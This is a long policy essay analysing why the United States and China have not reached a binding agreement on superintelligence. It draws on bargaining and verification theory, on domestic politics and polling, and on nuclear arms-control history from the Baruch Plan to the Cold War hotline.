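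Abraham and colleagues also studied a repeated race, in which AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Suppose that the final gain from speeding up alone is 2 points more than the shared cost, and that until then a country earns 0.2 points more per round by keeping to the normal pace. By their formula, two countries that each settle on one pace until AGI arrives can sustain caution as long as the chance of it arriving in a given round stays below about 9%. Above that, the final gain outweighs the steady returns. If the model is right, an agreement would become harder to keep as AGI came closer. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a similar model with risks that accumulate along the way, which could instead create conditions for cooperation.

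All of these games leave out a lot. They treat a country as one decision-maker, although companies do most of the racing and leaders have rivals at home. They mostly offer a choice between racing and holding back, but a real agreement would have to define which research counts as racing. In the repeated game above, a catastrophe subtracts 20 points and play continues, but after a real catastrophe there might be no next round. The payoffs are also invented, so the useful results are the turning points and what moves them, not any particular percentage.

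### Holding out for better terms

The game treats restraint as a single option, but two governments could write many different agreements and would disagree about which was best. The political scientist James Fearon analyzed this problem in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998). In his model, two states first hold out for the terms they prefer, even though the delay harms both, until one gives way. They then have to keep the agreement, under much the same conditions as in the repeated game above.

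A long future makes agreements easier to enforce, because a state that cheats has more to lose, but it also makes states bargain harder, because the side that wins better terms will enjoy them for longer. Fearon gives an example in which the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest case the model allows, they reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time, and the average wait is one year. If they discounted the future by only 2% a year, the same formula would give an average wait of five years.

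Fearon found this kind of reasoning in the early Cold War. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States its greatest bargaining power, which it should not "cheaply" give up. Dulles could hold this view even if he thought the arms race was dangerous, as long as he expected that the Soviet Union would eventually be unable to keep up.

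Each side would have good reason to hold out for better terms in an agreement on superintelligence. A freeze at present levels would suit the United States, which is ahead, while an equal ceiling on compute would suit China, which has much less of it. Each can also hope that waiting will improve its position, because export controls might widen the gap, as Washington wants, or China might close it. Bessent showed some of Dulles's confidence when he said the talks were possible because America was "in the lead".

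Fear should bring an agreement sooner, because in Fearon's model states settle faster when going without one harms them more. But the state that seems to suffer less can hold out for better terms, so each has a reason to look unworried. When Trump calls the danger a hoax, or Beijing calls it fear-mongering, they may mean it, but a privately alarmed government would also have reason to say so.

If leaders expected superintelligence within a few years, they would have less reason to hold out for better terms, since those terms would not last long. They would also have less reason to keep the agreement. Deadlines can also discourage holding out. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, which ended in 1967, governments made the key concessions only when the American negotiators' authority was about to expire. AI has no comparable date that everyone can foresee.

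Fearon also expected that governments which think an agreement is unenforceable will not bargain seriously. They will discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. The US–China Dialogue and the undefined "guardrails" from Shenzhen fit this prediction, but they would fit equally well if the leaders didn't take superintelligence very seriously, so they don't prove the theory. The model's prediction of delay is also less certain when states can offer compromises, because its main version allows only two possible deals.

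### Inspections that reveal too much

More inspection would make cheating easier to detect, but states often refuse it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. An agreement has to let inspectors see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side learns how to attack or outcompete the state it is inspecting. If inspectors need to see more than the host can safely show, no agreement is possible.

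In their model, the two sides could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. Sufficiently thorough inspection would remove the advantage of cheating, and both states would save the cost of an arms race. Agreement is therefore hard because inspectors would also learn other things. Fearon recounts that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made the same point when the American diplomat Averell Harriman promised that inspectors would not spy, replying that you can't stop a mouse in a room from going for the cheese.

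Coe and Vaynman found the trade-off in very different periods, including the years between the world wars. The great powers limited their largest warships without inspections, because shipyards took years to build a battleship, mostly in the open where spies could see it. They failed to limit aircraft because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military models, and only close inspection would have revealed the difference. Britain refused that inspection partly because it would have shown how low its military stocks were.

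Iraq, for example, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to enter the presidential palaces and question the office that had hidden the weapons programmes, but Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office was in charge of his personal security. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide, and invaded in 2003.

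A data centre is large, slow to build and hard to hide, but its purpose is harder to verify because the same chips can train a medical model or one that brings superintelligence closer. To tell the difference, inspectors might have to examine the training methods, the data or the model itself. They could then learn how to catch up with a rival, how its armed forces use AI, or where its systems are weak. A spy would gain far more by copying a model than by photographing a missile, because the spy's government could run the model.

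Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe made a similar argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy, so they reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's other military forces, but inspectors of a leading AI model could learn about many of them.

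One proposal is for leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance by requiring military systems to run on separate hardware. Companies might join to keep government customers and access to markets. The distinction could make some weapons easier to limit, but it would do little about superintelligence, because people could lose control of a civilian system just as easily as a military one.

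Coe and Vaynman suggest two ways of easing the trade-off that could apply here. A trusted third party could inspect each side and report only whether it was complying, although Iraq's experience shows why a state might doubt the inspectors' neutrality. Better technology could let each side watch the other from outside, as satellites did for some nuclear weapons. Proposals to check chips and electricity use, rather than the models themselves, follow this approach.

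The trade-off can also change without new technology. In the talks that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States first demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. Narrower inspections protected both sides' other secrets, and both sides were still satisfied that the inspections would catch serious cheating.

### Threatening sabotage instead

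Governments that can't agree on inspections might still deter each other. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence. A state might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil the rival's training runs and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. The paper calls this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already roughly describes relations between the great powers.

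Threatening sabotage does not require a treaty, inspectors or trust. In the 2% game, suppose that successful sabotage cuts the payoff for racing alone from 3.6 to 0.6, the same as when both sides race. Holding back would then be the better choice if sabotage had more than a 20% chance of success. This assumes that the attacker loses nothing by carrying out the sabotage and that it doesn't start a war.

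The first objection to this kind of deterrence is that a government has to detect a rival's bid for superintelligence in time to attack it. A training run that could lead to superintelligence may look like any other large run, and the decisive advance could be a better method running on chips already in use. Defenders of deterrence can reply that it has never required certainty, and that huge data centres and the companies that run them are hard to keep secret. But a government that acts on suspicion will sometimes attack an ordinary commercial project. Sarah Kreps, in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, because states could misjudge each other's progress.

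Another objection is that sabotage could escalate. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection, points out that the victim of a covert attack may not know who was responsible, which makes it harder to deter such attacks by threatening retaliation. If the victim does trace the attack, it could grow into a larger war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would already make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, and exchanges of sabotage would be unlikely to calm such a crisis. Supporters answer that states would start with small, deniable steps and make clear in advance what would provoke larger ones.

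In his chapter in that volume, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy another's nuclear forces or defend itself perfectly against them. If so, a nuclear power that fell behind could still deter an invasion, and would have less reason to risk a war by bombing data centres. Mueller answers that leaders act on what they believe, so a false fear of being disarmed could still lead to an attack.

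The threat also works only while both sides remain vulnerable, and each has good reasons to protect its data centres. Mueller notes that the American AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies, so it would be physically and politically hard to keep vulnerable on purpose. China might then read ordinary security improvements as preparation for a bid.

Sabotage could probably delay a project, but as a lasting arrangement it has many of the problems that make treaties hard. Both sides would need to know what counts as a bid for superintelligence and be able to tell when one was under way. If they could agree on those points, they would already have much of what a treaty needs.

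A government can reduce its exposure without a binding agreement. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. The United States could do this whatever China decided. These measures would help against a hostile state with better AI, but much less against a superintelligence that no state controlled.

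## What can a leader gain at home by leaving the matter open?

A leader who leaves the question of superintelligence open can keep claiming credit for an AI boom, avoid a fight with companies and legislators, and still tell worried voters that talks are under way. A binding limit would put those advantages at risk immediately, for a benefit that people might never notice. Political scientists and diplomats have described several ways leaders gain from delay, but having a reason to avoid a subject doesn't prove that a leader is deliberately avoiding it.

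### Keeping an issue from reaching a decision

Some political questions never reach the people who could decide them. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz (1963) used the term "nondecision-making" for limiting decisions to "safe" issues by shaping a community's values, procedures and institutions. In one of their examples, school administrators in a small American town had serious complaints, but the town's leaders held rural values, mostly had no professional training and by tradition decided everything unanimously. The administrators expected to get nowhere, so they didn't raise their complaints, and the leaders never had to vote against them.

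People who worry about superintelligence may behave similarly. Amodei, for instance, gave the Security Council a grave warning but asked only for narrow agreements. Amodei may have asked for little because governments would have refused more, and officials in Washington and Beijing may keep similar worries to themselves, but both claims are only inferences.

Bachrach and Baratz distinguished a nondecision from an open decision not to act. Trump's refusal in September to slow down was a decision by that standard. The term "nondecision" better fits the earlier summits, whose declarations stopped mentioning loss of control without any government having to vote against it. Bachrach and Baratz also expected that once a suppressed issue became public, its opponents would openly use their advantages against the people raising it. Trump's talk of a "hoax" and Beijing's talk of "fear-mongering" fit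 that prediction.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of nondecisions confuses hidden control with a general, unplanned bias. The objection applies here because a summit host who prefers to discuss investment can push superintelligence off the agenda without meaning to suppress the topic.

### Avoiding blame

Weaver (1986) argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about earning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains.

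A limit on superintelligence would be an extreme case. If the United States slowed down and a Chinese company took the lead, voters would know which president had agreed to the limit. If the limit prevented a catastrophe, critics could say that none would have happened without it.

Timing also gives Trump a reason to leave the matter open. His term ends in January 2029, a little over two years from now. Even if the chance of an AI catastrophe were 5% a year, there would be about a 90% chance (0.95 × 0.95) of getting through two years without one, while the economic costs of a slowdown would begin almost at once. This reasoning depends on the danger being spread over many years. A president who believed Amodei's warning about the next six to twelve months would expect to still be in office when the disaster came.

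Weaver listed several strategies that politicians use to avoid blame, and some of Trump's statements resemble them:

- **Scapegoating.** Trump has accused opponents of data centres of helping Beijing. The House Energy and Commerce Committee also suspected that China was fuelling the opposition and asked the White House to look into it, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.
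- **Passing the buck.** Calling the Department of Justice "our guardrail" makes prosecutors responsible for safety. The "morally binding" accord leaves much of it to the companies.
- **Jumping on the bandwagon.** Trump began to talk about "joint guardrails" with Xi about two weeks after the Democrats won the midterm elections.

The documented record doesn't show the motive behind these statements. Trump may really think prosecutors are enough, and the date of the Shenzhen summit explains the timing of the last remark at least as much as domestic politics does.

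Trump is also claiming credit rather than avoiding blame. He renamed the technology and has made American leadership in it a top priority. *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, a study of asbestos policy, traces how the US Congress moved from one to the other and relates the shift to changes in what the public believed. Asbestos is only one case, but if AI followed the same course, visible harm would make leaders keep their distance from an industry they now praise.

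*Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Reeves, 2022) reports that people think better of executives who take responsibility during a crisis than of those who deflect it. But the finding concerns crises that people can already see, and a leader who acted early on superintelligence would first have to convince voters that there was a crisis.

### Getting a deal approved at home

Any agreement between Trump and Xi would need support in both countries. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) compared international negotiation to a game played at two tables, where a leader faces foreign governments at one and legislators, government agencies and interest groups at the other. He used the term "win-set" for all the agreements that could win approval at home. A deal is possible only if the two leaders' win-sets overlap.

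Suppose the United States and China were negotiating only over how much compute China could use for frontier training, as a percentage of the American amount. If the Senate would approve anything up to 40% and the Chinese leadership would accept nothing below 60%, no deal would be possible, however well the two presidents got on. If the Senate would go up to 70%, they could settle anywhere between 60% and 70%. An American president who persuaded Xi that the Senate would go no higher than 62% would get better terms. American negotiators used this tactic in the Panama Canal talks, repeatedly warning the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

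An agreement would have to satisfy senators who distrust China, companies that fear losing their lead, and military and intelligence agencies that want the best models. China would probably ask for chips. There may be no terms that both governments could get accepted at home, but nobody can be sure until they discuss specific ones. Before the Washington summit, a former Trump official told Politico, "There isn't a deal to be had on AI" (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *Don't Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*). It's unclear from the quotation whether the main obstacle was Beijing or American politics.

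A leader may also promise something in good faith and then fail to get it approved. Putnam called this "involuntary defection" and thought the fear of it could be as fatal to cooperation as the fear of cheating. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban that Clinton signed, so China could reasonably doubt that Trump would deliver a limit on American AI laboratories, especially since Congress has not created a regulator to enforce one.

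Putnam's main example is more encouraging. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. The governments kept nearly all their promises. In each country, a powerful minority inside the government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and used their pressure to win the argument at home. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant in public and let other leaders appear to push him into a policy he privately favoured.

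Washington may have a similar minority on AI safety. In June, Trump signed an order creating voluntary government tests of frontier models, a week after pulling it at the last minute. Transformer described the signing as a victory for Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, and a defeat for David Sacks, who had led the opposition. Bessent later negotiated the incident channel with China. Voluntary tests are much weaker than a binding limit, though, and nobody has shown that Bessent wants one.

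### Agreeing on words with different meanings

Governments that disagree can sometimes agree on wording that each reads in its own way. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity, a phrase often credited to Henry Kissinger. He helped negotiate one example, the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which the United States "acknowledged" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China but did not endorse it. Both governments could then improve relations without settling the dispute.

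The terms "guardrails" and "human control" are similarly open to interpretation. On 26 September, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Two months later, he said that the leaders agreed on the need for guardrails. Since nobody had defined "guardrails", he could make both statements without openly contradicting himself. The first could reassure supporters of the industry, while the second could reassure worried voters.

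China also avoided a disagreement over the new name for AI. Its foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The ministry could thus be polite without changing its own vocabulary.

The different wordings are on record, but no public evidence shows that officials left "guardrails" vague on purpose. They may not have worked out what they meant by it. Trump said that he and Xi had not discussed a definition of superintelligence, whereas the negotiators in 1972 knew exactly what they disagreed about.

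### Growth, company money and military demand

A limit on frontier AI would threaten an investment boom that supports the American economy. In March, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion, and AI spending was helping drive US growth, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributed part of the latest upward revision to the AI build-out.

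Share prices react to politics as well as profits. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, two days after the midterms. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors were worried about financing and returns, and about whether the Democrats' victory would slow the construction of data centres. A treaty that limited frontier training could alarm them more. But if the boom ended by itself first, a limit would do much less damage.

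The companies also have good access to politicians. Transformer reported in June that Altman had met administration officials, the Republican speaker of the House and the leader of the House Democrats. Senior officials had reportedly discussed taking government stakes in the major AI companies, an idea Altman had raised with Trump. A government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money by restricting it. Ten administration officials may already have together held up to $43.8 million in SpaceX or xAI stock.

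Campaign money gives legislators another reason for caution. According to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026), AI billionaires, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen, put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation. Anthropic has backed a rival network that supports safety rules. These reports document access, holdings and donations, but they don't show that any of these changed a decision about China.

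The armed forces and intelligence agencies want advanced AI too. The National Security Agency reportedly uses Anthropic's technology for hacking. The Pentagon plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Neither the hacking nor the command needs superintelligence, but both organisations would have reason to oppose any limit that might leave them with weaker systems than a rival's.

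### Why admitting a threat to survival is costly

Politicians usually weigh risks against benefits. A president can admit that some people will lose their jobs to AI and still argue that the gains are larger. A president would find it much harder to say that AI might kill everyone and then argue for building it as fast as possible.

Once a leader says publicly that the danger is real, people will ask what the government is doing about it, and a dialogue with China would sound like a weak answer. Opponents would quote the admission after every AI accident. Investors would start to expect restrictions, so some of the economic damage could come before the leader introduced any. The leader would also have a duty to act, even though no law creates one, because any government's first responsibility is to keep its people alive.

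Trump has avoided the problem by dismissing the danger. He drew parallels between AI and climate change at the UN General Assembly (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*), and returned to the comparison four days later. He said that people who wanted brakes on AI thought "everybody's going to be dead", just as they had predicted with global warming.

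Climate policy also shows that leaders can admit a grave threat and still disappoint the people who fear it most. Biden called climate change an existential threat but approved the Willow oil project in Alaska in 2023, which angered many environmentalists. Admitting a threat therefore makes inaction politically harder, but still possible. Denial is risky too, because a leader who had called the danger a hoax would have little defence after a disaster.

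### Xi's incentives

American elections cannot fully explain the lack of an agreement, because China has not accepted a binding limit on superintelligence either. Xi does not face a competitive election, and China removed presidential term limits in 2018, which in principle makes it easier for him to accept sacrifices now for benefits that arrive decades later.

An authoritarian leader still needs support at home. Putnam pointed out that the approval process need not be democratic, citing the Japanese military's special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. In China, the groups that matter probably include senior Party figures, the armed forces, the security services and the ministries responsible for technology. Outsiders know little about how these groups would judge a deal on superintelligence. The Party will hold its next congress in 2027, and an apparent concession to Washington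 on a major technology before then could be awkward, although that is a guess.

The leadership also depends on economic growth and on its claim to be making China strong and independent. Accepting an AI slowdown that many Chinese people already distrust could look like weakness. Censorship gives Xi more control over the agenda than any American president has. The Party can discourage discussion of a danger, or permit it in *Qiushi*, without facing an opposition party that demands action.

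Speaking vaguely in favour of safety also has advantages abroad. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, argues that Xi's phrase about human control lets Beijing present itself as the responsible power. The phrase also fits China's offer to share AI with poorer countries. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Such countries might see a strict limit on frontier AI as a way to deny them technology.

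### Public concern without much pressure

Most Democrats and Republicans agree that AI is moving too fast, and such agreement is rare in American politics. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), a poll published in October, found that 64% of adults held this view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. A few months earlier, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought the pace was too quick.

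Fear for human survival is harder to measure because the answer depends heavily on the question. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents in Quinnipiac's September poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In March, 41% told YouGov they were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed said AI was *likely* to cause human extinction.

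Even 27% is a large share of voters to think extinction likely, but this belief has little effect on what they want from politicians. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's survey named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, while only about 2% thought extinction likely and did. That 2% is roughly 7% of the people who expect extinction, barely more than the 6% among all voters, though rounding makes the comparison approximate. Expecting AI to end humanity hardly seems to make a voter more likely to treat it as a priority. Some may think that nothing can prevent extinction, or that it will happen long after they are dead.

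Voters have pushed much harder on effects they can see. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. The Star reported that 65% in the same March poll opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures. A politician can satisfy many of these people by moving or taxing a data centre, without making a promise about superintelligence.

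Transformer's December article *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law. They would change American rules without committing China to anything, but a regulator with these powers would make an American promise more believable.

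Party competition has slowed such efforts. In June, House Democrats signalled strong opposition to a bipartisan AI bill because they did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterms, according to Transformer. Many safety groups also opposed it, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical. The midterms are over, but both parties will soon be thinking about the 2028 presidential election.

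A leader who made a deal could still gain a lot of credit. Altman suggested a shared Nobel Peace Prize. The praise would begin at the signing, while the safety benefits would come later. But voters may doubt that an agreement would work. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. A leader could also get much of that credit by vaguely promising guardrails, without inspections or a Senate vote.

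Public concern has not produced a commitment, partly because few voters make one a condition of their support. Those who want action disagree about what to do, and wanting to slow AI down does not necessarily mean wanting an agreement with China. The companies and agencies that would lose from a limit are fewer, but they are better organised and know what they would be giving up.

### Calculation, disbelief or inattention?

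A leader who avoids a commitment may privately fear superintelligence but think the drawbacks of acting are too great, may think the danger is imaginary, or may never have thought about it carefully. These attitudes would look similar in a summit readout but should lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

| What to look for | Calculated avoidance | Disbelief | Inattention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private preparations | The leader orders plans for a loss of control while dismissing it in public | The leader sees no need for plans | Officials may make plans that the leader has not read |
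| Strong new evidence of danger | Private views change before public ones | The leader rejects it, or changes position openly | A good briefing makes a large difference |
| A fall in the political cost of acting, with no new evidence | The leader moves towards a limit | No change | Little change |
| A serious offer from the other country | The leader bargains over timing and how to present it at home | The leader refuses, or treats it as a way to win something else | The leader leaves it to officials |

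Roytburg found a gap between what the administration said and did in September. Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, while Bessent was proposing an incident channel to China. The gap is some evidence that the public position was calculated. But a government that feared only hacking would also want the channel, so the gap doesn't show that Trump privately fears superintelligence.

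Disbelief is a simpler explanation for Trump's own words. He has repeatedly called the danger a hoax. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* reported that he gave an openly competitive reason for refusing to work with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." His later remark that superintelligence "may be too super" fits disbelief less well, but it looks more like a passing thought than a hidden conviction.

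The three explanations can overlap. A leader with much to lose from believing in a danger may find the sceptics' arguments unusually convincing, without deciding to mislead anyone. There is too little public evidence about Xi to favour any of the three explanations.

The coming months offer a partial test, because the midterms are over and the fall in AI shares has already reduced some of the enthusiasm for the boom. If Trump moved towards a specific limit without a new accident or scientific finding, political calculation would become the more likely explanation for leaving the matter open until then. Private records would be better evidence, especially any instructions Trump or Xi gave to prepare for losing control of an AI system, but governments may keep those secret for decades.

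## How did states reach binding nuclear agreements?

The first and most ambitious attempt to control nuclear weapons by agreement failed. In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States proposed that an international body take over the dangerous parts of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries signed their first treaty restricting their nuclear programmes in August 1963. The agreements that followed were much narrower than the 1946 proposal, and those that limited the two countries' own missiles and warheads have since ended.

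### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

At the start of 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. The UN General Assembly had set up an Atomic Energy Commission without a dissenting vote, and the US government needed a policy to present to it. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson led a committee to develop one. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal electricity agency, led the committee's technical advisers, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. They published their plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, in March.

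The advisers thought inspections alone could not enforce a ban on bombs if countries were free to develop nuclear power. Wu (1972) explains their reasons in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress. Making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would often have to judge what a country intended. Inspection would also require many experts, and few good physicists would want to spend their careers policing other countries. The advisers also expected that countries which distrusted each other would start secret programmes as insurance, however many inspectors there were.

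They proposed that an international authority own and run the dangerous operations, including uranium mines and the reactors that make plutonium. Countries could still operate research reactors and power stations under licence. If only the authority could mine uranium, any national uranium mine would break the agreement, so inspectors would not have to judge what it was for. Because mining is the first step towards a bomb, other countries would also have time to react. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would gain too much if the system collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their territory.

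The Acheson-Lilienthal report did not provide for automatic punishment for violations. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history, enforcement would depend on openness and cooperation, and therefore on relations between Washington and Moscow. Acheson and Lilienthal accepted that their plan was only a warning system and thought complete security was impossible.

The advisers argued for leaving some activities in national hands partly because they believed that producers could "denature" nuclear fuel, making it useless for bombs but still good for power stations. This turned out to be impossible. If an agreement on superintelligence relied on an unproven safety technique, that technique might also turn out not to work.

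### Baruch, Gromyko and the order of steps

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. Senators were nervous about giving away atomic secrets, and they trusted Baruch, who promised them there would be no agreement without the consent of Congress. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the earlier report, and he changed it in two main ways. Because mining interests objected to international ownership, he let mines stay in national or private hands under the authority's supervision. He also insisted that violators be punished, and wanted to stop them from using a veto in the Security Council to escape punishment.

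On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different plan, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Committees would work out how to check compliance, each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

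The commission's scientists reported in October that they had found no technical reason why control could not work. The political disagreements were harder to resolve. Most members wanted to let the authority's inspectors go wherever their work required. The Soviet Union would accept periodic visits to declared sites but not permanent inspectors, and its proposals contained almost nothing about finding secret sites.

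The veto probably got more attention than it deserved. Baruch thought that a threat of punishment was worthless if a violator could block it. But Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could still go to war without the Council's approval. Abolishing the veto would therefore have made little practical difference, and the proposal gave Moscow an easy objection. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, suggest that Baruch had stressed the point so much in public that it became difficult to drop.

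The order of the steps mattered more. Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. The United States would therefore give up its bombs only at the end, and it never said when it would stop making them. But a survey of raw materials, including the Soviet Union's, was one of the first steps. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. Gromyko's proposed sequence had the opposite fault, because the United States would have disarmed within months without knowing whether any system of control would follow.

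No order of steps could fully protect both sides while only one had the bomb. The United States and China would face a milder version of this problem if they agreed to limit AI, because the first to open its laboratories would reveal its secrets before knowing whether the other would follow.

In December 1946, the commission approved a report based largely on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The majority could not make the Soviet Union take part. The UN suspended the talks in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet bomb test. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

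### Was the Baruch Plan a sincere offer?

Historians disagree about this, partly because the people behind the plan wanted different things. The advisers who wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report seem to have believed it could work. Truman was interested at first but gave up around mid-1946, as relations with the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, got worse. Zaidi and Dafoe report that most historians think Baruch was weakly committed at best. On this view, Baruch regarded the plan as the most the United States could safely offer, and did not much mind if the talks failed, because the country would keep its lead. Zaidi and Dafoe also cite the historian Shane Maddock's harsher view that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda.

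The Baruch Plan would have committed the United States to giving up a weapon that no other country had. But it also let the Americans stop partway, after learning about Soviet resources and giving up very little. Baruch could have been sincere about the plan even though Stalin would have been foolish to sign it.

Soviet sincerity is at least as doubtful. Stalin had already decided to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Historians think Moscow made its own proposal mainly for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks failed for several separate reasons and that better diplomacy alone would not have saved them. They think the outcome might have been different if the two countries had already had equal forces, or if Stalin had died in 1945.

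*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames the Baruch Plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. It calls such a surrender "largely symbolic" in arms control. That seems to understate what the Soviet Union would have given up in 1946. Inspectors would have seen how weak the country was after the war and located the sites that the United States might want to bomb. Some Americans did want to bomb them. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would attack Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviet Union accepted the plan.

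Many officials in Washington also felt little urgency because they thought the United States was far ahead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need about 20 years to build a bomb. Two science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had correctly estimated three or four years. The United States lost its monopoly before obtaining anything in exchange for it. Bessent's confidence that America is "in the lead" in AI may be better founded, but Groves's mistake is a reason to be cautious about any plan to negotiate later from strength.

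### From the Cuban crisis to the INF Treaty

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. After American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, the US Navy blockaded the island, and the leaders bargained mostly by letter. One long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about half a day to reach President John F. Kennedy. Partly to save time, Khrushchev used Moscow radio to announce that he would remove the missiles.

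The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because officials thought written messages were less likely to cause misunderstandings. The agreement specified the cable route and the equipment, and required each government to deliver messages to its leader promptly. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Washington used the hotline to explain to Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the fighting. The planned US–China incident channel has a similar purpose, but its published texts don't specify a route, equipment or a duty to deliver messages promptly.

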